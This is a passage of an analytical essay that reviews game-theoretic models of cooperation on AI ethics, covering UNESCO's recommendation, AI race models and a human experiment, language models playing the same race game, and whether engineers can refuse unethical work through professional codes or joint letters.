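This unanimity is less impressive than it sounds, because no state had to ratify anything or give anything up to join in the applause. LaCroix and Mohseni had treated ratification as cooperation and assumed that it would require some sacrifice from each state. According to the text, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, yet the member states include countries known to use it for mass surveillance, as IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out at the time. In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, those who say they will cooperate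 do so. They acknowledge in a footnote that promises requiring little sacrifice can be dishonest and that those requiring more are easier to believe.

Some governments have used the recommendation, however. UNESCO developed a readiness assessment that governments can use to find out how prepared they are to put the text into practice. In its review of 2024, UNESCO says it helped 60 member states that year bring the recommendation's principles into national laws and policies. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* reports that India published its assessment in 2026. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO say that more than 70 countries are implementing the recommendation, and that Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana drew on it for national AI strategies in 2025. UNESCO is reporting on its own work here, and a national strategy may be no more binding than the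 recommendation.

Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana all score above the world average of about 35 out of 100 on the Global Center on AI Governance's index. The index is only a partly independent check, because the Center built it partly from the recommendation, so a government that copies the text into its strategy is likely to score well. The figures on what governments did are more informative. Worldwide, the Center found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a framework was in force. In Africa, the rate was 66% for frameworks on labour and skills but only 20% for those on ethics and sustainability. One plausible reason is that a country benefits from training its workers whatever other countries do, whereas limits on AI can have drawbacks for it. The Center also found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries.

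A more recent agreement comes closer to LaCroix and Mohseni's advice. In September 2026, ministers from 25 UNESCO countries, including Brazil, Egypt and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on AI in education, according to Panamá América's *Países de Unesco se comprometen a vigilar el uso de IA* (2026). They promised to protect children's interests and cognitive development, and teachers' rights. The group is small, membership is voluntary, and the declaration covers one subject. It is too new to have a record, but if Brazil protects its pupils, they benefit whether or not Egypt does the same, an advantage that the model also assumes.

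### When the harm is global

In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, a group that fails harms only its own members. A university department that ignores a guideline on personal data may well suffer the scandal itself. But if a careless laboratory released an AI model that helped someone start an epidemic, even members of the most careful laboratories could fall ill.

Small groups lose their advantage when avoiding harm depends on the total number of cooperators. Suppose the 100 researchers work in 20 groups of five, but everyone escapes harm only if at least 50 of the 100 cooperate. If each of the others has a 50% chance of cooperating, the probability that one researcher's choice decides the outcome is 0.08, and the largest sacrifice worth making falls from 0.19 to 0.04. If each has a 40% chance, the largest sacrifice worth making falls to about 0.006.

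Small groups have other strengths that the model leaves out. Members can see who is cheating and put pressure on them, as in the communities with defined membership that Ostrom studied. A small group can also develop a cheap testing method that outsiders then adopt. But neither strength lets the group make a careless laboratory elsewhere follow the guidelines.

Imitation is also less reliable when the harm is rare. In the model, the payoffs that people compare include the expected loss from a failure, but real researchers see each other's publications, salaries and products, not the risks they are taking. If ignoring a guideline saves work every year and carries a 1% annual chance of disaster, the people who ignore it will look more successful in about 99 years out of 100, and others will copy them.

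### Is it acceptable to overstate the risk?

People in the model act on the risk they perceive, so guidelines could increase cooperation by making the risk seem greater. LaCroix and Mohseni stress that estimates of risk should be accurate. But they add that overstating the consequences of failure may do less harm than understating them, because failing to cooperate when it matters is worse than cooperating unnecessarily. They note that this argument is common in writing about risks to human survival.

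The argument is sound as advice about how to act under uncertainty. If a laboratory doesn't know whether a danger is small or large, it can reasonably prepare for a large one. But telling other people that the danger is large, without good reason to think so, is dishonest and can leave them worse off. Suppose the true value of *r*·*m* is 0.05 but an expert group announces 0.5, and everyone in a group of five then cooperates, each giving up 0.1. Each ends up with 0.9, but would have had 0.95 on average if they had all defected.

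Exaggeration also makes people less likely to trust later warnings. Suppose the researchers discover the exaggeration and from then on believe only half of any announced risk. A real danger then arises with an *r*·*m* of 0.3. In a group of five where half of the others cooperate, an honest warning would have made cooperation worthwhile up to a cost of 0.11, but the limit is now 0.06. An agreement that costs 0.1 therefore fails, although everyone needs it. An author who states the full range of uncertainty and recommends caution avoids both problems, though perhaps with less immediate effect.

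### Disagreement about what is ethical

The model assumes that there is one norm and that everyone gains if enough people follow it. The guidelines support this only superficially. Jobin and colleagues found that they were converging on five principles (transparency, justice and fairness, the avoidance of harm, responsibility, and privacy) but differed considerably on what these principles mean, why they matter and to whom they apply.

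The hiring tool from the beginning shows how much the definition of fairness can matter. Suppose 100 members of a majority and 100 members of a minority apply, and a test rates 50 of the first group and 30 of the second as qualified. One vendor's tool selects exactly these 80 people, and the vendor calls it fair because it treats equally qualified applicants alike. Another vendor's tool selects 40 people from each group, and that vendor calls it fair because both groups have the same chance of selection and the test may itself be biased. Each vendor can accuse the other of defecting from the principle of fairness. Smaller groups and lower costs would make it easier for the vendors to follow a standard, but they would still have to decide which one to follow.

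Several reviews suggest that such disagreement is widespread. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* examines 112 documents from 25 countries and reports meaningful differences between those written by governments, companies and non-governmental organisations. In *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020) point out how similar the people who wrote these documents are to each other, so even the agreement on principles may not reach far beyond them. *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* cites Brent Mittelstadt's criticism that principles are not enough to deal with the practical issues AI raises. LaCroix and Mohseni themselves say that AI research has no consensus on guidelines, but they don't change the model to allow for this.

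Governments disagree as well. In July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO, about two years after rejoining it (Michigan Public, 2025). Radio Tamazuj's *President Trump withdraws US from UNESCO* says the withdrawal takes effect in December 2026. In *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural*, State Department spokesperson Bruce (2025) accused the agency of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes" and objected to its admission of Palestine as a member. These reasons have little to do with AI, so the withdrawal does not show what the government thinks of UNESCO's AI recommendation. Still, a government that objects to an organisation's values is not free riding when it ignores that organisation's guidelines, because it may not regard the result as a benefit.

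Letting every group write its own rules, as the advice about decentralisation implies, is one way to live with disagreement, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell who is being careful. Of the companies that publicly said they followed a framework, 44% cited something other than the well-known ones, and Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO observe that this makes companies difficult to compare. A company can also pick rules it already meets.

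Agreement alone would not be enough either. LaCroix and Mohseni point to medicine, where professional norms are much older than in AI. Medical guidelines have sometimes had little effect on doctors' behavior when other incentives conflicted with the guidelines, even when the doctors agreed with them.

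## Does falling behind make people take more risks?

In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, a researcher who ignores a guideline saves effort but does not get ahead of anyone. In a race to build the most capable AI, the time saved could decide who wins. Several researchers have modelled races in which each competitor chooses how much safety to give up for speed. In a recent experiment, people competed in such a race for money.

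### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

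Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both start out completely safe, a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01, a gain of about 0.01 because a win is worth 1. The cut also creates a 1% risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens half of the time, so the expected loss is 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams make the cut. They keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.5, where a win is worth only half as much and the gain from a further cut no longer exceeds the loss. These choices are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team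 can do better by changing only its own choice, and they lead to disaster in half of all races.

With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives a safety of µ/(*e*·*n*), capped at 1. The danger therefore grows with the number of teams and their hostility to each other. It shrinks as µ rises, because skill then matters more relative to skipping precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1.

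| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge of capabilities made the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. With two teams and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses 0.4 and one with 0.2 chooses 0.1. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it can take more precautions when its lead is larger. With full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1, because the runner-up could otherwise overtake it by dropping all precautions.

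Adding teams can reduce the danger. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With µ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Askell and colleagues' advice that companies should open themselves to scrutiny. They mainly want companies to learn how careful their rivals are, whereas the teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are. A company could publish what it spends on testing without revealing how soon its next model will be ready, although detailed test results would probably reveal its capability too. Knowing a rival's capability can also make a race less intense. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that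 states compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close.

The safest case in the table assumes that teams don't know how capable they are. Armstrong and colleagues thought this described AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the task would be. The assumption fits less well now that companies can compare their models' benchmark scores.

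### Three thresholds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies a race in which unsafe companies mainly endanger themselves. In each of many rounds of development, a safe company completes one step and an unsafe one completes *s* steps. The companies share a small profit in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. With probability *p*, an unsafe company suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

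If the prize is much larger than the profits along the way, four payoffs describe the whole race. Each can be written as a share of the "prize rate", which is the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe company needs to finish.

- Two safe companies get 1/2 each, because they finish together and split the prize.
- An unsafe company racing against a safe one gets *s*(1 − *p*). It wins the whole prize *s* times as soon, provided it has no setback.
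- A safe company racing against an unsafe one gets 0.
- Two unsafe companies get *s*(1 − *p*)/2 each.

The next table works these out for companies that gain 50% in speed by being unsafe, so that *s* is 1.5.

| Risk *p* | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 |
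| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |

At a risk of *p* = 0.2, two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones, so the companies have no dilemma. When *p* rises above 1/3, the 0.75(1 − *p*) that each of two unsafe companies earns falls below the 1/2 that each would earn if both were safe. From there up to 2/3, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company still earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does. Above 2/3, the 1.5(1 − *p*) that an unsafe company earns against a safe rival is also less than 1/2. The race then becomes an assurance game, in which a company does best to be safe if its rival is safe and unsafe if its rival is unsafe.

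Being safe is still a gamble just above 2/3. At a risk of 0.7, a company has to be 82% sure that its rival will be safe before it does better to be safe itself. At 0.8, it has to be only 43% sure. Game theorists call a choice risk-dominant if it is the better bet for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either thing. Safe play brings 1/2 or 0, and unsafe play brings 1.5(1 − *p*) or 0.75(1 − *p*), so safe play is risk-dominant when

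1/2 + 0 > 1.5(1 − *p*) + 0.75(1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is above 7/9, or about 0.78. In a large population whose members copy success, the risk-dominant behaviour is also more likely to replace the other.

Han and colleagues give the same outer thresholds, 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), which are 1/3 and 7/9 when *s* is 1.5. They call the range between them the "dilemma zone" and say that it needs regulation. Their payoffs also imply the threshold at 2/3, but they do not use it to divide the zone. This threshold affects the remedy, because good evidence that a rival was being careful could be enough between 2/3 and 7/9, but not between 1/3 and 2/3.

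Beliefs may therefore decide a race above 2/3. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), the journal version of the paper, says that believing in a race can have consequences that make it real, even if there was none at first.

The threat of retaliation does little here, although it kept the two hiring vendors honest when they met every year. Han and colleagues include companies that start out safe and then copy their rival's choice in the previous round. In a short race for a large prize, these companies do no better than ones that are always safe, because an unsafe rival is already ahead by the time they respond and the prize comes only once. Extra competitors make matters worse. With five companies, the lower threshold stays at 0.33 but the upper one rises from 0.78 to 0.94, since it takes only one unsafe company to win the race.

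When the prize is so distant that the profits along the way matter more, companies can be too cautious. In the paper's main example, two safe companies earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each before any setback. If nobody detects unsafe work, both companies would do better to be unsafe when *p* is below 0.5. But companies that copy their rivals' caution tend to prevail over unsafe ones once *p* is above 0.25. Han and colleagues conclude that society would gain from more risk-taking when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.5.

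That conclusion depends on their measuring society's gain as the average payoff of the companies in the race. Their supplementary analysis lets a setback hurt the rival too, but nobody outside the race. This doesn't change the thresholds in a short race, because a safe company facing an unsafe one would earn almost nothing anyway. At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe companies earn 1.2 together and two safe ones earn 1, so unsafe development leaves the world worse off if it does more than 0.2 of expected damage to everyone else. Gan's lower estimate for a race at full speed, a 25% chance of catastrophe, would fall in what Han and colleagues call the "innovation zone", where unsafe development counts as the better outcome. Governments therefore can't rely on the lower threshold to decide when to let companies race.

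The companies in this model also ignore whether they are ahead or behind. They follow a fixed rule or copy their rival's last move. Theory alone doesn't settle whether those who are behind take more risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a state lagging behind a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

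### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and asked each to represent a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In every round, the two players simultaneously chose between safe and unsafe development, then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps.

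Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. If both players chose safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2, or the two shared them if they were level.

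The chance of losing everything earned in the race rose with a player's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had made the unsafe choice in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Only winners and players who tied ran this risk. Players who finished behind kept their round payments, no matter how many unsafe choices they had made.

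Such a race lasts nine rounds on average. Two players who always choose safe can expect 59 points each, while two who always choose unsafe can expect 61 each if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. If players had to pick one behaviour and stick to it, the races at 60% and 90% would both be assurance games, with unsafe play risk-dominant at 60% and safe play at 90%. In theory, then, these two groups should behave very differently. In the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built for the experiment, the main settings produce 98% unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60% and about 2% at 90%.

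No such difference appeared. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. This may be because real players can mix safe and unsafe moves. Against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that move carries only a 10% risk and raises the expected result from 59 points to about 99.

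The experimenters preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before they collected the data. They expected less unsafe play at 90% than at 60%. They also expected unsafe play to be predicted by a participant's taste for risk, which they measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles. The data supported neither prediction. They then added the group with a maximum of 10%, which chose unsafe 64% of the time. The gap of about eight percentage points is only just statistically significant by the usual standard. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the averages are clear.) People may therefore respond to the size of the risk, though far less than the theory predicts.

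### What the exploratory results show

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their hypotheses, then searched the data for other patterns. Such exploratory analysis is a normal way to find ideas, but its results need more caution. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. With ten independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of getting at least one "significant" result is still 40%. Preregistration limits this risk by fixing the comparisons in advance.

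The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to choose unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient was 0.61 to 0.64 in the fullest versions of the analysis, which means the odds were about 1.9 times as high. A player who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time after the opponent chose it. Chance would rarely produce a link this strong, and it is consistent with many earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which people often copy each other's last move.

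Even so, the size of the effect is uncertain. The experimenters' preregistered statistical method accounts for how unsafely each pair played overall, and with it the coefficient drops to 0.28 and narrowly misses significance. Part of the link may therefore come from some pairs playing more recklessly than others throughout the race, either because two bold players happened to be matched or because an early unsafe move encouraged more unsafe moves.

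The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In one version of the analysis, the odds of a player choosing unsafe were about 1.3 times as high for each step the player was behind, a barely significant result (*p* = 0.048). The result was not significant in an otherwise identical version that left out the player's first move (*p* = 0.113). Both results apply only after rounds in which both players had chosen safe. After rounds in which both had chosen unsafe, the estimates are in the opposite direction, with the player in front slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. The estimates are also in the opposite direction in the simpler versions, which use a single figure for all situations.

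A player's position is hard to interpret because it depends on the player's own choices. Unsafe moves put a player in front, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to play unsafe from the start, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. A player who has fallen behind has also usually faced an unsafe opponent, and may be reacting to that opponent's behaviour rather than to the score. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their analysis does not isolate cause and effect. An experiment could do so by giving randomly chosen players a head start, or by having people play against a program that picks its moves at random.

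The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it cannot show that competition made people less careful than they would have been alone, which is the main claim of the race models. Its best-supported finding is narrower, that people in a race tend to respond to unsafe moves by making unsafe moves themselves.

### Language models in the same race

A team that included both experimenters then had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares the models with the human participants over the first five rounds. People chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

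OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, with 54%, but it did not play like a person. The opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but a weak predictor of what GPT-5.4-nano would do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, choosing the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Each model's play also varied less than that of the human players. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven typical patterns of play and found all eleven among the human players, but only two in Claude Opus 5's races.

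Changing the prompt to describe the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. People's measured willingness to take risks made practically no difference to how they played.

Pham and colleagues also ran some races with three to five companies, which let them look at position again. Without instructions to be bold, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, as we would expect if fear of falling behind leads to risk-taking. With those instructions, it chose unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect the order reversed because unsafe moves help put a company in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies, but these trials were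 small, and the payoffs and prompt length changed along with the number of companies.

It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but could work out the current state of a race only 37% of the time and update it after a move 22% of the time. In a pilot study, retelling the same game as a different story changed this model's choices when the letter P stood for the safe move, but not when the letter Q did. The test covered only Qwen, so it doesn't prove that the seven larger comparisons have the same problem. But it shows that a model can produce a plausible series of moves without following the game, so language models are a poor substitute for human participants until somebody has checked that they can follow it.

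### From players to companies

Real companies differ from these players in ways that could make them either more careful or less. The players competed for about 20 minutes for a few pounds, could not talk to each other, and faced no regulators, customers or courts. A company has a reputation to lose and can negotiate with its rivals. But the players saw their risk on the screen in every round, while a company may not know whether its chance of a serious accident is 1% or 50%, and much of the damage may fall on others. Players who finished behind were also no longer in danger, whereas a company in second place that skips its tests can still cause a disaster.

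We can therefore learn little about any particular company from the numbers in these models, because nobody can look up *s* or *p* for a frontier developer (one that builds the most capable AI models of its time), and a moderate change in either would move the race from one kind of game to another. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the link between short experiments and long-term behaviour as an open question in the field.

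The tendency to respond in kind is the result most likely to carry over to companies, since it has appeared in many other games. But the players saw immediately and without error whether their opponent had been safe, while a company usually has to guess. A company that wrongly guesses a rival is being unsafe, and cuts its own testing in response, may give that rival a real reason to cut testing too.

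## Why can a researcher or engineer not simply refuse?

Companies need engineers to carry out a decision to cut testing, so engineers might be able to stop a race between companies by refusing. Strümke and colleagues attribute the rarity of such refusals to the developer's priorities. Society wants ethical AI, and the company wants to make a profit and survive in its market. The developer wants ethical AI too, as a member of society, but cares most about keeping a job.

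Engineers at Volkswagen faced such a conflict when the company programmed diesel cars to limit their pollution only during inspections. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) recounts that engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities. The extra pollution caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States, and the scandal had cost Volkswagen about $30 billion by 2017.

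Strümke and colleagues compare the developer's position to the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) to act on its behalf, but the two want different things. In the textbook case, the agent cheats the principal, as when an estate agent underprices a house to sell it quickly. A developer who wants to repair a biased hiring tool also departs from the employer's wishes, but for the applicants' sake. The usual remedies, such as bonuses and closer supervision, would therefore make things worse, because they bring the developer back into line with the employer.

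According to Strümke and colleagues, the dilemma fits neither the tragedy of the commons nor any other well-known example. They don't explain why, but one difference is that Hardin's herdsmen all face the same choice and harm each other, whereas here the employer punishes the person who cooperates.

However, the developers face a familiar game among themselves. Suppose only two engineers can finish the hiring tool. Keeping the job is worth 10 to each, and a fair tool is worth 2. If both refuse to finish the biased version, the company has to keep them and fix the tool. If only one refuses, the company dismisses that engineer and the other finishes the biased version. The table shows one engineer's payoffs.

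| | Other engineer refuses | Other engineer complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineer refuses** | 12 | 0 |
| **Engineer complies** | 10 | 10 |

This is an assurance game. Refusing has an expected payoff of 12*p*, where *p* is the probability that the other engineer will refuse, so it is the better choice only if *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. If ten other engineers could do the work and they decide independently, each must be about 98% likely to refuse for refusing to be the better choice. The company can also turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma by offering a bonus of 3 to anyone who finishes the work alone.

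### Does the dilemma "spiral upwards"?

Strümke and colleagues argue that the dilemma "spirals upwards" from developers to companies and that only a solution at the developers' level can remove it. If no developers were willing to do unethical work, companies could not gain an advantage from it. They say that rules for companies would set off a search for loopholes.

The reasoning is valid, but it depends on almost every capable developer refusing. If 95% of 1,000 engineers refuse, the remaining 50 are enough for a team. A handful of companies might agree more easily than thousands of engineers. But some people are hard to replace. Few researchers have led the training of a frontier model, and if 20 of them walked out, they might delay the next one by months. Whether being replaceable excuses an engineer who takes part is a separate, moral question.

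If German developers refused to build a system, a company could still have it built in another country. Strümke and colleagues want developers everywhere to share core values and each country to certify its own developers. But they note that several countries already use AI for mass surveillance, and a government that wants such a system is unlikely to revoke the certification of the people who build it.

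AI has taken over much of the programming. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research itself. If a company needs ten engineers instead of a hundred, it has to find only ten who are willing to do the work. An AI model may decline some tasks, but the company that trains it has a lot of influence over which ones. Engineers may therefore have more bargaining power now than they will have in a few years.

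The claim that the dilemma can be solved only at the level of individual developers is too strong. A heavy enough fine on biased tools would work even if vendors could easily hire engineers willing to build them. Strümke and colleagues accept that legal regulation of companies is necessary, and that relieving developers of their dilemma would not solve every problem of AI ethics.

### A profession on the model of medicine

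They propose making AI development a single profession with a binding code. The law would require everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI to have a licence, but would leave the content of the code to the profession. National organisations would keep a register of developers and write and update the code, and a developer who broke it could lose their licence. An engineer could then refuse unethical work without much fear, because any replacement would be bound by the same code.

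In the two-engineer game, suppose losing a licence lowers an engineer's payoff by 40, because it rules out every similar job. If an engineer who complies has a 10% chance of losing it, the average payoff from complying is 10 − 4 = 6. Refusing is then better when *p* is above 1/2, instead of 5/6. If the chance of losing the licence is more than 25%, refusing is better whatever the other engineer does. The code would therefore work only if the professional body could find out fairly often who had refused and who had not.

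Medicine took a long time to build such a system. The British and American medical associations drafted their first codes in the nineteenth century. The World Medical Association issued its Declaration of Geneva in response to the crimes of German and Japanese doctors in the Second World War, and revised its declarations after later scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Strümke and colleagues hope AI can establish its code before a comparable disaster occurs.

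AI has no equivalent of the institutions that enforce medical codes of ethics. Most countries require doctors to hold a licence, and medical regulators can strike them off the register, whereas anyone may train a neural network and no organisation can bar an engineer from the field. A doctor who breaks the code on a hospital's orders could lose their career, so the doctor has a strong reason to refuse and the hospital has a reason not to ask. Strümke and colleagues admit that even this system does not always protect doctors.

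It is also harder to say who belongs to the profession. Statisticians, designers, linguists and lawyers may all work on a hiring tool, and some of them already have a professional body. A company could avoid the rules by giving its developers another job title. Several organisations might publish competing codes, or large companies might pay for a code that suits them. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge these problems and reply, correctly, that analysing obstacles will not remove them, but they do not explain how to remove them.

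Unlike a surgeon, who knows who the patient is, an engineer may write only a small part of a system and not know whom it affects. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed 181 software developers. About three-quarters said they understood always or most of the time how their code fitted into the product, but only about a third always knew how it affected users. Deadlines were another obstacle. Of the 22 respondents who put meeting a release date first, 14 said this interfered with ethical considerations, though the group is too small for a precise estimate.

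Placing an ethicist in each development team would not solve the problem, because the ethicist would also be an employee who could lose their job. Strümke and colleagues give the example of Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics research until the company removed her in 2020 after a dispute over a paper.

### Does a code change decisions?

Computing already has a professional code, but it is not enforced through licensing. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, adopted one in 1972 and updated it in 2018. That year, McNamara and colleagues tested whether the code influenced the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

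Participants imagined they had just become lead developer at a fictional company. The experimenters told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work, most adapted from questions programmers had posted online. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

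Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 cases, for students or for professionals. In a case resembling the Volkswagen scandal, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment's result does not prove that the code of ethics has no effect. With groups of about 50, the experiment would probably not have detected a change in 15 of every 100 answers. The comparison group had also just read that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics. Participants also only said what they would do in an imaginary job, where refusing had no consequences. Real engineers have more reason to comply, which makes the result more discouraging.

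McNamara and colleagues list six earlier studies of codes in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no significant effect. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites their experiment and several other studies to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. We can learn little from any of this about the binding code that Strümke and colleagues want, since nobody in the experiment could lose a licence.

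More hopefully, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 had. McNamara and colleagues suggest teaching developers through well-known scandals. But the students who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics, so researchers would have to tell the story to a randomly chosen group to find out whether it makes a difference.

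### Acting together

Employees can also act without a professional body. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But the protest did not stop the work, because the Pentagon gave it to other companies. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025.

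*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the next well-known letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

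*Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, has 1,171 signatories. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research if necessary. They say that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

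A joint letter lowers the risk to each person who signs it. If employers were prepared to dismiss five signatories chosen at random, each would have a 38% chance of dismissal with 13 signatories and a 0.4% chance with 1,171. Employers could safely dismiss everyone only in the smaller group, because they could hardly replace a thousand AI researchers. Organisers and the first to sign are less protected, since they are easier to single out. As the list grows, each new name also adds less to the letter's influence, so people may again leave signing to others.

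A letter can also create common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows something, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Two engineers may each be ready to refuse, and each may have heard this about the other. But if neither knows that the other has heard, each may still expect the other to give in. Signing a public letter removes that doubt, which in an assurance game may be enough for both to refuse. One reason John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave for signing *Pacing the Frontier* was that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

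The signatories took less of a risk than their number suggests. They included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), so many employees were agreeing with their bosses. The signatories also did not ask anyone to slow down yet or promise to refuse work themselves. Although the letter is good evidence that people at rival companies see the same problem, it gives little reason to think they would give anything up to solve it.

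In September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what he said. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

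These accounts complicate Strümke and colleagues' picture of a developer who mainly wants to keep a job. Some people stay because they think a less careful person or company would otherwise do the work. A licence might protect them if they refused, but it would not change that belief unless the rivals' engineers needed a licence too.

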